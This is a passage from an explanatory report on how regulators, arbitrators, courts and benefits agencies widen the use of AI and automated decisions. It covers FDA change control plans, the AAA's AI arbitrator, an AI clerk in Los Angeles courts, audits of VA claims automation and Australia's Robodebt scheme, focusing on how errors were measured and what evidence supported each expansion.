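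2. A protocol for each change, which covers the data, the retraining, the tests and the results the software must achieve.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the maker will control the risks.

The current version, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), keeps this structure. It is guidance, so makers may propose another way to meet the law. But departing from an approved plan can make a product illegal to sell.

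A plan can cover better performance, new sources of the same kind of data, and sometimes extra training for a particular group of patients within the population the FDA has already approved. It can't change the intended use. The 2024 guidance illustrates the boundary with imaginary products:

| Authorized software | A plan can cover | Needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Flags X-rays that may show a misplaced feeding tube | Catching more misplaced tubes; working with more X-ray machines | Flagging collapsed lungs |
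| Helps primary care clinicians assess skin lesions | Using phones whose cameras meet a set standard | Using heat-sensing cameras; a version for patients |
| Warns that an intensive care patient has become unstable | Fewer false alarms | Predicting instability before it begins |

In the feeding tube example, the maker retrains the software on the same collection of images, and it detects collapsed lungs just as accurately as misplaced tubes. The maker still has to apply again because its plan didn't include a method for testing how well the software detects collapsed lungs.

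The version of the skin software for patients is a different kind of expansion because, even if the lesions and the analysis stayed the same, patients would use it without a clinician. The FDA considers this a source of new risks that the plan didn't address. The same reasoning would probably apply to an X-ray tool that began issuing reports without a radiologist. American products generally haven't reached that point. Hall (2026), in *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod*, describes newly cleared software that helps detect abnormalities on chest X-rays. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026) covers a tool that writes preliminary reports. The designation speeds up the FDA's work with a company but doesn't authorize the product for sale.

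Under a plan, the maker must set the pass mark for its tests in advance. If an update fails for a reason the maker can't resolve, the maker may not release it. The maker should also compare each update with the original product as well as with the latest version. Otherwise, each update might lose one percentage point of sensitivity and still look acceptable next to the version before it, and after five such updates the product's sensitivity would be five points lower.

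Even a planned change can fall outside the plan if the maker tests it differently. In another of the FDA's examples, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as planned, but has to use a different reference standard (the method for determining the right answer), so it needs a new application. Under this rule, a maker couldn't switch to a more lenient way of counting agreement after seeing the first results, as Utah effectively did when it went from one reviewing doctor to two.

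These gates work best for products that begin with a narrow use. ChatGPT Health accepted questions about emergencies from the start, so there was no earlier stage in which to test whether it was ready for them. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that consumer health tools may need safety tests before release, as medical devices do, and that makers should at least show that their tools handle emergencies safely.

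## How are courts and arbitrators widening the cases AI works on?

American courts and arbitration bodies have no equivalent of the FDA, so each decides for itself when an AI may take on a new kind of dispute. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a nonprofit that organizes private dispute resolution, opened its AI arbitrator to construction cases in November 2025 and had added commercial cases by December 2026. The Los Angeles County Superior Court is testing an AI clerk on civil motions, under a contract that also covers criminal motions. Both institutions have been clearer about which cases might come next than about what the AI must achieve before it takes them on.

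### How the AI arbitrator works

In arbitration, the parties let a private arbitrator decide their dispute instead of a court. The AAA's system uses generative AI to prepare decisions in disputes between two parties who argue entirely through documents. The service's web page, American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*, describes the process:

1. Each side submits a position statement, its evidence and the law it relies on.
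2. The AI summarizes the claims, exhibits and law, and the parties correct any mistakes.
3. The AI writes a summary of the whole case, with a timeline, and the parties comment on it.
4. A human arbitrator reviews the AI's summaries of the key issues, then its analysis of them.
5. The AI drafts an award, which the arbitrator revises, signs and issues.

The parties can point out a misread invoice in the second or third step, but they never see the analysis or the draft award. If the AI reads every document correctly but misapplies the law, only the arbitrator can catch the mistake before the award is final.

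The AAA built the system with QuantumBlack, McKinsey's AI arm. They trained it on more than 1,500 construction awards and refined it with expert-labeled examples, according to the law firm Akin Gump's briefing *International Arbitration* (2026). The AAA started with construction because it handles many such cases and values speed in them, as LawNext's *AAA Readies November Launch of AI-Powered Arbitrator for Construction Disputes* (2025) reported. At launch, the service took only low-value cases without complicated facts or law. The AAA considers the tool "not suitable" for disputes that depend on live witnesses or complex facts, according to the law firm Dechert.

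Human review is the main safeguard, but it uses up the time the AI is supposed to save. The legal blog Simple Justice, in *Will AI Arbitrators Work?* (2025), asked how the process would differ from a human arbitrator using AI to draft a decision. An arbitrator who rereads every exhibit saves little time, while one who reads only the summaries can't tell what is missing from them. Gorer (2026), in *AI Arbitration*, warns that arbitrators could slip into approving drafts because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

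*The AI Arbitrator*, a May 2026 post on the American Arbitration Association's own site, expects the opposite. It predicts that arbitrators will be extra vigilant because they know they are part of an important experiment. That is plausible for the first cases. But if it is true, the early record will come from unusually careful reviewers and may overstate how well the system will perform once the work becomes ordinary.

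### From construction to commercial disputes

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) announced plans to expand its AI arbitrator on the day the service opened. In *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), it promised new industries, new case types and higher-value claims. Disputes with several parties or across borders would follow in later phases, after "thoughtful design and testing." The AAA set no accuracy target or minimum number of cases in the announcement.

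Cases were slow to arrive, partly because both parties must agree to use the AI, either in a contract before any dispute or after one begins. *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), an article by another law firm, Quinn Emanuel, reports that this was part of the reason the system had issued no awards by March 2026. In mid-May the system was still open only to construction disputes. By early December it also accepted commercial ones, so any live awards that supported the expansion were at most about nine months old.

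On its web page, the AAA advertises cost savings of 35–45% and decisions 20–25% sooner in "commercial and construction cases." Further down, it attributes similar figures to early results in construction disputes. Akin Gump had already reported the figures in February, before the first award, and attributed them to trials. The time savings are also smaller than the 40–50% implied by the AAA's projection that a typical case would take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75. The page doesn't show how many cases the system has handled or how often arbitrators changed its drafts.

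Speed and cost are the wrong evidence for this step, because a system could save as much time on commercial disputes as on construction disputes while making many more mistakes. The AAA could get better evidence from its large archive. It could run the system on old commercial cases that were not in the training data and publish how often the AI favored the same party as the arbitrator and awarded a similar amount. The arbitrators' awards wouldn't always be right, but large or frequent differences would show where to look for mistakes.

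"Commercial" is also a broad label. Some of these cases resemble construction disputes, since the arbitrator reads a contract, checks what each side delivered and works out what is owed. Others depend on different law. Suppose a bakery buys an oven that never heats evenly, complains to the seller eight months later and asks for its money back. Under the American law on sales of goods, a buyer who accepts a faulty product can lose every remedy by waiting too long to tell the seller. The papers might look like those in a dispute over a badly installed roof, but a system trained on construction awards was probably given few examples of that rule. Gorer makes the related point that training data from one industry's awards can carry assumptions about liability and damages that don't hold elsewhere.

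In March 2026 the AAA announced the Resolution Simulator, which uses the same technology to produce a simulated, non-binding decision from one party's documents (American Arbitration Association, 2026). Dechert reported that the simulator would cover commercial disputes from June and that the AI arbitrator would expand later in the year. That order was sensible because a bad simulation does less harm than a bad award. But a simulator that receives only one party's documents can't show how well the AI weighs both sides of a dispute, and the AAA could check whether a simulation was right only if an arbitrator later decided the same dispute.

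The consent rule protects people who distrust the AI but makes the record harder to interpret. Parties who both choose a quick procedure once they are in a dispute probably have a simpler or friendlier one than most. If companies start naming the AI arbitrator in their standard contracts, it will receive disputes that neither side would have chosen to send it, so the cases would become harder even though their official category stayed the same.

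### An AI clerk in Los Angeles

In February 2026 the Los Angeles County Superior Court began testing Learned Hand, a tool that combines language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. CalMatters' *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* reports that six judges and their research attorneys use it mainly to research the law, summarize motions and help draft tentative rulings. A motion is a request for the judge to decide something during a case, such as whether one side must hand over documents, and a tentative ruling is the judge's provisional answer.

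The current tests cover civil cases. The contract, worth about $314,000, includes a roadmap for testing the tool in the criminal, family and probate divisions. It names two kinds of criminal motion, those asking the judge to exclude evidence from a trial and those asking for relief after a conviction. Nathan Hochman, the county's district attorney, called both incredibly important and said he didn't want to risk an AI getting a criminal case wrong.

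These motions would raise the stakes and require different skills. A motion to exclude evidence can depend on whether the judge believes a police officer's account of a search. Good summaries of arguments over document requests in a contract case are weak evidence of how the tool would treat that officer's account.

Court officials would not give CalMatters detailed criteria for expanding the tool's use. David Slayton, the court's executive officer, said the tool would stay in the civil division "until the court leadership is comfortable" and that the court would evaluate it every quarter. A spokesperson later said the court holds the tool to the same standards as law clerks, including accurate research, sound analysis and neutral writing. Those standards are reasonable, but the court can't use them to decide whether the tool is ready for harder cases without a limit on how many errors it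 would accept. Learned Hand says it tests for accuracy and bias, but it had published no results when CalMatters reported on the trial.

The court says it tests the tool on motions that judges have already decided, although the contract also allows tests on live cases. Using decided motions keeps mistakes away from litigants and lets the court compare each draft with a human ruling. But these tests can't show how judges will behave when they read the AI's draft before making up their minds. One Los Angeles judge told CalMatters that judges might treat the tool's first analysis as a reference point and then struggle to move away from it.

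That judge was talking about petitions under California's Racial Justice Act, which lets people challenge a conviction or sentence they believe racial bias affected. At a lunch in March, two of the judges who lead the criminal division said the tool could one day produce tentative decisions on whether to deny these petitions or let them proceed. The court later confirmed that the contract permits this but said no work on it had begun. Shlomo Klapper, Learned Hand's founder, said this use would require a separate module, built with the court and tested for bias. Language models can reproduce bias in their training data, and an analysis of COMPAS, a risk score used in criminal justice, found racial disparities in its errors.

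Delay does harm in criminal cases too, since someone with a good claim may sit in prison while the petition waits. If the court ever uses AI here, it could follow Canada's rule for visa applications and let the tool recommend that a petition go forward, never that it be denied. A judge would still have to read every petition the tool did not recommend. This would limit the harm from the worst mistakes, but it would save less work.

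Riverside County's court signed a $10,000 agreement for the same tool in February. Klapper suggested starting with a common civil motion and then expanding "quickly once we earn our stripes." He also asked for a list of the court's most painful tasks. An executive named civil disputes over document requests and attorney fees. For criminal work, the court suggested the cases "with the largest paper records," such as parole revocations and death penalty habeas petitions, in which a condemned prisoner argues that the conviction or sentence was unlawful.

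Choosing by workload is reasonable for simple cases, where a lot of paper often means a lot of repetition. In a death penalty case, the record can be long because the trial was long and lawyers have fought over it for years. A court that chooses by workload can therefore start with its most repetitive motions and move next to some of its hardest and most serious cases. Riverside hasn't taken that step. Seven civil and probate attorneys have access to the tool, mostly to draft research memos, and the court's chief executive told CalMatters that the court had no criteria for expansion because it didn't know whether it would expand at all.

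### Are small claims simple?

Some small claims are repetitive. The local court in Frankfurt, near one of Europe's busiest airports, receives many claims from passengers whose flights were late or canceled. Its tool, Frauke, works only on these claims. It picks out details such as the flight number and length of delay, and offers the judge standard passages from earlier judgments. European law bases compensation largely on flight distance, so most of these cases depend on a few facts that are easy to check.

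Even this category contains harder cases. An airline owes no compensation if "extraordinary circumstances" caused the delay and it couldn't reasonably have avoided them. The EU's top court has held that a collision with a bird qualifies, but that a wildcat strike by an airline's own staff after a surprise restructuring announcement does not. The passenger's claim form may look the same either way. Frauke's narrow scope helps because the court can list the usual defenses and check each one, which would be much harder for a category as broad as "claims under $10,000."

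A limit on claim value wouldn't keep out cases like the decorator's $200 claim. Small claims can be harder to decide well than large ones, because the parties often have no lawyer and nobody can afford to investigate.

Suppose a builder claims $6,000 from a homeowner for a finished bathroom. The builder uses software that stores every invoice and message, and submits 40 labeled exhibits. The homeowner sends a one-page letter complaining about the tiles. Neither mentions that the builder had no license, which in California would normally defeat the claim. The homeowner doesn't know that it matters. An experienced arbitrator might ask about it. An AI that works from the submissions could write an accurate summary that both sides would approve, and still recommend the wrong result. The language models that Afane and colleagues tested on unemployment claims had the same weakness. They usually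 reached a decision even when a required fact was missing.

Limiting cases to documents doesn't remove questions of credibility either. The AAA argues in its May post that the AI won't have to judge whether witnesses are believable because no witnesses appear. But suppose the homeowner says that the builder agreed over the phone to include the heated floor, and the builder denies it. Somebody still has to decide whom to believe, with less evidence than if the two had testified. A documents-only case avoids this problem only if the documents settle the dispute or the parties agree about what happened.

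Both institutions could screen for these features before looking at the amount. A court might send a claim to a person if only one side has a lawyer, if the two accounts of a conversation conflict, or if one side has submitted almost nothing. Such rules would catch the builder's claim against the homeowner even though nobody had noticed the missing license. They would also send many easy claims to a person, so the court would have to measure how much time it still saved.

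### When the alternative is no decision

The best argument for using AI in small disputes is that many people currently get no decision. Suppose a subcontractor has a 60% chance of winning $5,000, so the claim is worth $3,000 on average. If arbitration would cost the subcontractor $3,500, it makes sense to give up. If AI cut that cost by 40%, to $2,100, the claim would be worth bringing. Akin Gump adds that lower costs could spare people from having to accept bad settlements when they can't afford to continue.

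The human decision-makers AI is compared with also make mistakes. Bridget McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan who led the AAA when the service launched, repeatedly says in The Verge's *The surprising case for AI judges* that people are unreliable. An AI that made somewhat more mistakes than a careful arbitrator might still leave the subcontractor better off than having no hearing.

This argument is strong when the person choosing the AI would otherwise go without a decision. The AAA's consent rule limits how often that happens. A contractor who owes $5,000 and expects the subcontractor to give up has no reason to agree to a cheaper and faster procedure. A clause in the original contract would solve this, but the stronger party usually writes the contract and might write it to serve its own interests.

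Gorer is also concerned that expensive disputes will keep getting long human deliberation while cheap ones go to AI. Rich and poor litigants already get very different treatment, so a second tier could still help people who now get no hearing. It would be harder to defend if courts used it to replace hearings that people with small claims can already get. The argument from access also depends on the AI's decisions being reasonably accurate. According to the AAA's post, AI could help with crowded dockets only if there is proof that it gets the right result.

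### Why appeals reveal few errors

People usually have little reason to appeal when the AI gets a small case wrong, though an institution might hope they will. Somebody who wrongly loses $200 won't spend $300 to get it back, even if they are certain to win. The illustration below compares small and large claims, assuming that half of the appeals against wrong decisions succeed and all other appeals fail.

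| | Claims under $1,000 | Claims over $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong decisions | 500 (5%) | 20 (2%) |
| Wrong decisions appealed | 10 (2% of them) | 8 (40% of them) |
| Decisions reversed | 5 | 4 |
| Reversals as a share of all decisions | 0.05% | 0.4% |

The system makes mistakes two and a half times as often on small claims as on large ones, but a court that looked only at reversals would think it was almost perfect on small claims and eight times worse on large ones. If the court raised the limit because of the 0.05% reversal rate on small claims, it would be relying on a figure that mostly reflects how rarely people appeal.

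Limits on who can appeal can also hide errors. In California's small claims courts, a defendant who loses can get a new hearing, but a plaintiff who loses can't appeal that decision, so appeals wouldn't reveal that an AI had wrongly rejected many valid claims.

Arbitration gives even less information about whether an AI decided correctly. American courts can cancel an award for corruption, serious misconduct or an arbitrator exceeding their powers, but generally not for mistakes of fact or law. Akin Gump suggests that a losing party might challenge the use of AI by claiming that the tribunal exceeded its powers, or that the award wasn't "made by arbitrators," as the main international treaty on enforcing awards requires. Such challenges concern who made the decision, so even a successful one wouldn't show that the AI had reached the wrong result.

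Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reports that a Canadian decision set aside an arbitral award for relying too heavily on AI. The article asks how anyone could detect such reliance when the award contains no obvious sign, such as an invented case. Users of the AAA's system know that an AI prepared the draft, but they can't see what the arbitrator changed. Litigants in Los Angeles and Riverside may not know that AI helped write a document, because both courts' policies require disclosure only when AI has written it entirely. Both courts also refused to tell CalMatters whether the people involved know that the tool is being tested on their cases.

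## What did auditors find when veterans' claims were automated?

Courts and arbitrators have published almost nothing about how often their AI tools make mistakes. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) is easier to study because it has an independent inspector general, whose auditors can check the decisions on individual claims. They have examined automated claims twice. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Improvements Needed for VBA’s Claims Automation Project* (2023) covers software that summarized medical records for the staff who decided claims. The office's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) covers a rule-based system that granted benefits to survivors with no human involved. In both cases, the department's own quality checks missed most of what the auditors found.

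### High blood pressure as the simple first condition

The Veterans Benefits Administration (VBA), the part of the department that pays benefits, began automating claims in December 2021 at one office in Boise, Idaho. It started with one kind of request, from veterans who already had a disability rating for high blood pressure and wanted a higher one. Ratings run from 0% to 100% and determine the monthly payment. VBA chose high blood pressure because the criteria are objective. The rating depends largely on numbers in the medical file.

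The software used text recognition, language-processing models and search rules to look for blood pressure readings and medicines in the veteran's records, and listed them on a summary sheet. An employee called a rater then had to check the sheet against the full file and decide the rating. The sheet included a note that it didn't cover every source.

The auditors checked a random 30 of the 97 claims the project had completed by May 2022 and found 11 of the summaries deficient (37%). VBA said it had improved the search rules and encouraged the auditors to check more claims. They checked a random 30 of the 86 claims from June to September and found 17 of the summaries deficient (57%). With samples this small, the increase could be chance, but there was no sign of improvement.

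A careful reader would have caught some of the errors. One sheet dated a reading to January 1, 1902, for a veteran born in 1959, and listed several oxygen levels as blood pressures. Missing readings are harder to notice. In another claim, the sheet showed two readings, one of which was high enough to support a higher rating. It omitted a third reading from the same day, found only in the medical records, that was too low. The rater seems to have relied on the sheet and raised the rating, although only one of the three readings supported the increase. Raters told the auditors that they had to verify the sheet's contents anyway, and that there was a risk of raters deciding claims from the sheet alone.

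### A disagreement over the rule

The auditors judged 16 of the 60 decisions inaccurate, eight in each sample. A rating depends on the veteran's "predominant" blood pressure, meaning the most common or prevailing one, and VBA's offices disagreed about how many readings are needed to establish it. Faulty summaries were not the main cause of the errors.

VBA's manual calls for three readings at a disability exam. In December 2021, a leader of the automation project emailed the Boise office that one reading could be enough if it was consistent with the other evidence and wasn't taken during a period of distress. Raters said they would have decided the same claims differently outside the project.

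The department's lawyers later advised that the law didn't forbid relying on one reading. But the department's health service advised in a medical opinion that one reading wasn't enough, because too many things can affect it. In January 2023 the offices settled on three readings. VBA's reviewers then re-examined 35 automated claims that raters had decided on a single reading, and 27 needed correction.

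The numbers were objective, but deciding how many to require took judgment. The project had changed the rule as well as the technology, so its results couldn't show how well the software would support raters who followed the usual rule. VBA said in its defense that automation often exposes unclear policies, because software needs exact criteria. That is a good reason to start with one condition, provided someone clarifies the policy before adding more conditions.

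The auditors didn't check a matching sample of claims that staff had handled without the software, so they couldn't tell how much of the 27% error rate came from automation. VBA reported that raters were 97% accurate on automated blood pressure claims and about 95% accurate on others. But its ordinary quality reviews had covered only three of the 183 claims in the audit period, and had found no errors in those three.

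### How a faulty summary could count as accurate

Starting in June 2022, VBA's own reviewers examined 167 of the 183 summaries, including most of those the auditors later sampled. VBA reported that the summaries were 100% accurate.

It later explained that the reviewers had noticed deficiencies and passed them on. The project office counted a deficiency only if it came from a technical fault in the software's logic, and it decided that none did. By that definition, a sheet could still count as accurate if it left out a reading because the software had no access to the records. A contractor then took over the reviews, asked a broader question, and by January 2023 had found errors on all 37 sheets it checked.

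VBA objected that the auditors had judged an experiment in its earliest phase. The objection has some merit, because the project was small and a person decided every claim. Pilots are also useful for finding errors, such as software confusing oxygen levels with blood pressure. But VBA was deciding real claims without a reliable measure of the errors, and by January 2023 it had added 56 diagnostic codes, each representing a medical condition.

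### Which conditions came next, and why

The American Legion's *VBA expands automated claims system* (2022) announced the first additions, asthma and sleep apnea. VBA had planned to add three conditions per quarter, but the pace increased after August 2022, when the PACT Act extended benefits to more veterans exposed to burn pits and other toxic hazards. VBA switched to the conditions in the new law, and the Veterans Benefits Administration (2022) reported that all 26 were eligible for automation by December 5.

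Most of the other dates come from the House Committee on Veterans' Affairs' *From Months to Hours* (2024), the record of a June 2023 hearing. The table lists them beside the evidence on accuracy that VBA had at the time.

| Date | Expansion | Evidence on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| March–April 2022 | Asthma and sleep apnea | The project's own documents had noted unreliable summaries since January |
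| September 2022 | Three more offices | An internal review was under way |
| December 2022 | All 26 PACT Act conditions; four more offices | Auditors had presented faulty summaries and wrong decisions in November |
| May 2023 | Eight more offices | A contractor had found errors on all 37 summaries, and VBA had revised the software |

Raymond Tellez, the VBA official who testified, attributed the early expansion to the success of the process and positive feedback from staff. The raters the auditors interviewed had found the sheets less helpful than they expected.

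Tellez also presented it as an accomplishment that 27.5% of automated claims for a single condition avoided a medical exam, compared with 9.5% of traditional claims. Avoiding an exam helps a veteran whose file is complete. But some of the inaccurate decisions in the audit came from raters who should have ordered an exam and didn't, and such mistakes would have raised the percentage.

VBA reported that automated blood pressure claims took 25 days instead of 61. But the official in charge of quality sampling acknowledged that staff might simply have given these claims priority, an advantage that would disappear once most claims were automated.

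The software also had a harder task with the new conditions. A veteran who wants a higher rating has already shown that the condition is connected to military service, so the only question is how severe it has become. A veteran with a new claim must establish the connection too. The PACT Act lets VBA presume it for certain conditions, but someone still has to confirm that the veteran served at a qualifying place and time. Even perfect summaries of blood pressure readings would have been little evidence of whether the software could help establish a service connection.

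In December 2022 VBA finished a plan called Verify, Validate, Graduate, which requires software to pass a review at a few prototype offices before it moves to pilot offices, and another before national release. The first conditions passed in April 2023. The plan was an improvement, but it came a year after the first automated claims, and the auditors noted that it still relied on VBA's ordinary quality reviews to judge the decisions. Those reviews weren't designed to measure accuracy for a single condition.

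At the time of the hearing, VBA expected to add another 103 codes by the end of 2023, including codes for hearing loss and mental health. A later Department of Veterans Affairs document gave a total of more than 170. The VA Office of Inspector General did not close its recommendation to fix the blood pressure summaries until December 2025, four years after the project began.

### Survivors' benefits without a human decision

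When a veteran dies of a condition connected to military service, the surviving spouse, children or parents may receive a monthly tax-free payment. The Veterans Benefits Administration's system extracts data from the scanned application and death certificate and applies fixed rules. If the claim meets all of them, the system can grant the benefit, authorize the payment and produce the decision letter without human involvement. It passes every other claim to staff and can't refuse anyone, so its mistakes are less dangerous than those of Australia's Robodebt scheme, which automatically demanded money from people.

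VBA staff told the auditors that this automation began in May 2020, though the department gave the date as November 2019 in its formal reply. The auditors studied about 8,100 grants from September 2023 through August 2024 and found that the evidence supported most of them.

Nieberg (2026), in *A VA system paid out millions in ‘improper’ claims*, describes a family's unsupported claim that the automated system approved in two days, leading to payments of $22,692. The system had treated hypertension (high blood pressure) and pulmonary hypertension (high pressure in the arteries of the lungs) as the same condition. They are different, and the auditors said that linking them would require a medical opinion.

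### What the two samples of 80 showed

Early tests had suggested that the system was more likely to be wrong when hypertension had caused or contributed to the death. The auditors therefore drew a stratified sample, with 80 of the 1,003 grants involving hypertension and 80 of the other 7,485. (These totals include a few hundred grants that turned out to be outside the audit's scope.)

Hypertension cases made up half of the sample but only an eighth of the grants, so the auditors had to weight the results. Each hypertension case represented about 12 grants, and each other case represented about 90.

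Nine of the 160 grants had led to an improper payment, one that was the wrong amount or should not have been made at all. After weighting, this came to an estimated 418 grants, or about 5%. The estimate was imprecise, with a 90% confidence interval from 124 to 713, so the auditors reported a cautious minimum of 2% of grants and $2.7 million in improper payments. Their central estimate was $6.7 million. Both dollar amounts include underpayments, such as missing allowances for surviving spouses who needed a caregiver.

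The department objected that the report didn't explain how the auditors had determined that hypertension claims were "more prone to error." The auditors answered that they had not determined this. They had sampled extra hypertension claims to test a suspicion, and the weighting kept those claims from distorting the overall estimate.

The report doesn't break the nine errors down by sample, but readers can work out the split from the weights. Five errors among the hypertension cases and four among the others would represent about 420 grants (5 × 12 + 4 × 90), almost exactly the published estimate. That is 6% of one sample and 5% of the other, a difference of one case. The department was right to want the breakdown, which would have shown that the early suspicion had little support.

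A 5% error rate may be no worse than that of human staff. VBA's national reviews found that disability ratings were about 96% accurate in 2023. But those reviews covered other kinds of claims and used other methods, so a fair comparison would require the same auditors to check survivors' claims decided by staff.

### A checklist that tested only the grant

Nearly all of the grants had a legal or procedural defect, including those that paid the right person the right amount. Federal law requires VBA to give claimants a summary of the evidence and a list of the findings in their favor. None of the 160 decisions in the samples adequately summarized the evidence, and most listed only the death certificate. In 145 cases, the letter left out the favorable findings. The section for them usually referred survivors to a generic attachment about the law.

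These omissions can matter even to someone who has won, because a favorable finding binds later officials unless it was clearly wrong. Suppose VBA accepts that a widow was legally married to the veteran and grants the benefit, but she later disputes the date payments should have begun. A written finding about the marriage would help her if the next official questioned it. Other defects were much less serious, such as about 6,500 internal summary sheets that listed information in the wrong order.

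The department maintained that its decisions met all legal requirements and that the law sets no minimum number of favorable findings. But its own staff had agreed with the auditors in March 2025 about the missing evidence and in May about the missing findings.

VBA's quality reviewers could easily miss these defects because their checklist for automated claims covered only whether the software had read the data correctly, followed its rules and reached the right result. The checklist for claims handled by staff also covered the summary of evidence and other legal requirements. An automated decision could pass review even if the letter did not meet those requirements.

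VBA argued that the two checklists need not match because the staff checklist looks for differences between people that don't arise in software. This is partly right, since reviewers don't need to read thousands of automated letters to find an occasional slip. But software also repeats its omissions. A lawyer could have found this omission before launch by comparing a handful of letters with the statute, while reviewing more cases with the same checklist would not have helped.

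In April 2020 a VBA analyst reported in the department's defect tracker that the automated decisions listed only the death certificate. The unit in charge considered this sufficient because the letter would mention the application, and the department closed the report the same month. The auditors found similar problems in 20 more decisions from September and October 2025.

The auditors first shared their preliminary findings in March 2025. That month the department removed its manual's requirement for long explanations, which nearly all the automated decisions had failed to meet. The auditors accepted that a short explanation is often enough but warned that the system can't detect when a case needs more. In May, although the defects in the letters were known, the Secretary of Veterans Affairs announced improvements that would expand automation of survivors' claims and reduce "red tape."

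VBA has since planned a new platform and promised better letters by the end of October 2026. In July 2026 the VA Office of Inspector General closed its recommendation to revise the checklist but left open the one to make the decisions and letters comply with the law.

### What Congress had asked for

The PACT Act also told the department to modernize its benefits software and to explain to Congress how it would apply several principles:

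- Automation "should not be end-to-end."
- Claims processors should continue to make the decisions to approve claims and grant benefits.
- Automation should make decisions faster and more accurate.
- Automation should not weaken applicants' right to due process or the department's duties to assist and notify them.

The survivors' system seems to conflict with the first two principles, and its letters seem to conflict with the last. But a week before the act became law, the department's lawyers advised that the word "should" made the principles aspirational. In their view, the department only had to describe how it intended to incorporate them, and it could keep paying certain survivors automatically. The wording supports that reading, though the reading makes it more important that the department's description be accurate.

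The Department of Veterans Affairs' *PACT Act 701(b) 5-Year IT Modernization Plan* (2023) presents automation mainly as a way to help claims processors make informed decisions. According to the auditors, neither the plan nor its 2024 supplement disclosed that the system granted some claims for service-connected deaths with no human involved. Tellez's written testimony mentioned automatic payments to survivors, but these were payments that a different law allows without an application.

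Keeping a person in the decision would not have been enough by itself. The blood pressure project did so, and more than a quarter of the decisions auditors checked were still inaccurate. An employee who approved each survivor's grant might have caught the confusion over pulmonary hypertension, but would have caught the missing findings only if the job included checking the letter.

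## What happened when benefits agencies dropped the human check?

The automated system for veterans' survivors could only approve payments. Australia and Michigan let rule-based systems decide that people owed the government money, and both later had to refund what they had wrongly collected. Amsterdam and Nevada kept people involved. Amsterdam abandoned a fraud model after trying it on live applications, and Nevada has been testing a language model that drafts decisions on unemployment appeals.

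### How averaging turned a data match into a debt

Centrelink, the benefits arm of Australia's Department of Human Services, had for years compared the income people reported with what their employers reported to the tax office. This turned up roughly 300,000 possible discrepancies a year, according to the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman's report, *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017). Staff investigated the 20,000 or so with the highest risk. An officer contacted the person and, if that didn't settle the matter, required the employer to supply payroll records.

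The officer needed those records because benefits depended on a person's income in each two-week period, while the tax office usually had only a yearly total. Staff could divide the total evenly among the periods, a method called income averaging, but only after trying every other way to get the real figures. Their guidelines warned that averaging could give a wrong result for people who had worked only part of the year.

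From 2015, a scheme popularly known as Robodebt replaced this procedure. It made averaging the standard method whenever someone didn't supply better figures. The department stopped asking employers for records, so the person had to disprove the debt.

Take a student who earns A$13,000 from July to December and nothing from January to June. Australia's financial year starts in July and has 26 fortnights, so averaging gives the student an income of A$500 in each:

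| | July–December | January–June |
|---|---|---|
| Real income per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged income per fortnight | A$500 | A$500 |

Suppose the student claims benefits only from January to June and truthfully reports no income. Suppose also that the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$100 a fortnight, which is simpler than the real rules. The system would calculate an overpayment of A$200 a fortnight, or A$2,600 over 13 fortnights. A 10% penalty, which the scheme often added automatically, would bring the bill to A$2,860, even though the student owes nothing.

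The student's uneven income was typical. Peter Whiteford, a social security researcher, analyzed government data and found that almost nobody who received income had completely stable earnings, according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*. The system could average income over the dates of a job instead of the whole year, but this helped only if the employer had reported the dates accurately. In Glenn's example, a student works two weeks in each holiday, and the employer might report this as one continuous job.

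One woman who complained to the Ombudsman had studied in 2013 while doing casual work for several employers. The online system calculated a debt of A$4,386.09. She asked for a reassessment in November 2016, but a debt collector demanded the full amount in December. When staff recalculated the debt by hand in January, it fell to A$507.55.

### How the volume rose

The department expanded the scheme in steps, and Glenn's report gives the number of cases at each:

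| Start | Cases | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Before July 2015 | About 20,000 a year | Officers investigated and could require employers' records |
| July 2015 | 100,000 | Officers averaged the income if the person didn't reply in full |
| July 2016 | About 1,000 | The online system replaced most of the officers' work |
| September 2016 | 783,000 planned for 2016–17 | Full rollout of the online system |

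The cases changed along with the procedure at each step. Officers had always taken the highest-risk discrepancies first. The 100,000 cases in the second step were the next highest, and the online system received the rest. Glenn noted that this last group might contain a greater proportion of discrepancies that weren't debts. If so, results from the earlier cases would have overstated how often discrepancies in the online system were real debts.

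The second step also gave little evidence about the website. Everyone who responded in that period spoke to an officer, who could listen to an explanation and enter the figures. Online, recipients had to enter the figures themselves, and the department left the compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would go online.

### What the pilot measured

In 2015 the department ran a pilot with two groups, one of 1,000 people and one of 1,600. Staff did the work by hand. Of the cases, 69.6% produced a debt, averaging A$2,546. After the first letter, 40% of people got in touch, and half of those went ahead with the tax office's figures.

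The method produced a debt in 69.6% of cases, but the department could not know from this how many people owed one. Glenn's list of the pilot's results includes no comparison with payslips. When the Ombudsman's office later asked whether the department had modeled how many debts would be too high, the department said it had not.

The response rate should have been a warning. If 60 people in 100 don't reply and another 20 accept the tax office's figures, up to 80 could have debts based on averaging. The actual share was close to that. By late January 2017, 76% of the people in the online system (99,404 people) had debts based on averaging, according to the department's own figures. A royal commission gives these figures in the overview of its 2023 report, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

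In a May 2015 email, Jason Ryman, a director in the compliance branch, suggested that people who didn't reply were "satisfied with the information in the letter." He later admitted to the royal commission that some might never have received it, according to The Canberra Times' *Robodebt rolled out despite pilot problems*. Many had stopped claiming benefits years earlier and could easily have moved.

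About 2% of the people in the pilot appealed, which was below the normal rate. But by the time of the pilot report, reviewers had finished eight of the appeals and changed the decision in seven. Eight cases are very few, and most of the changes were slight, but the low appeal rate was no evidence that the other debts were correct.

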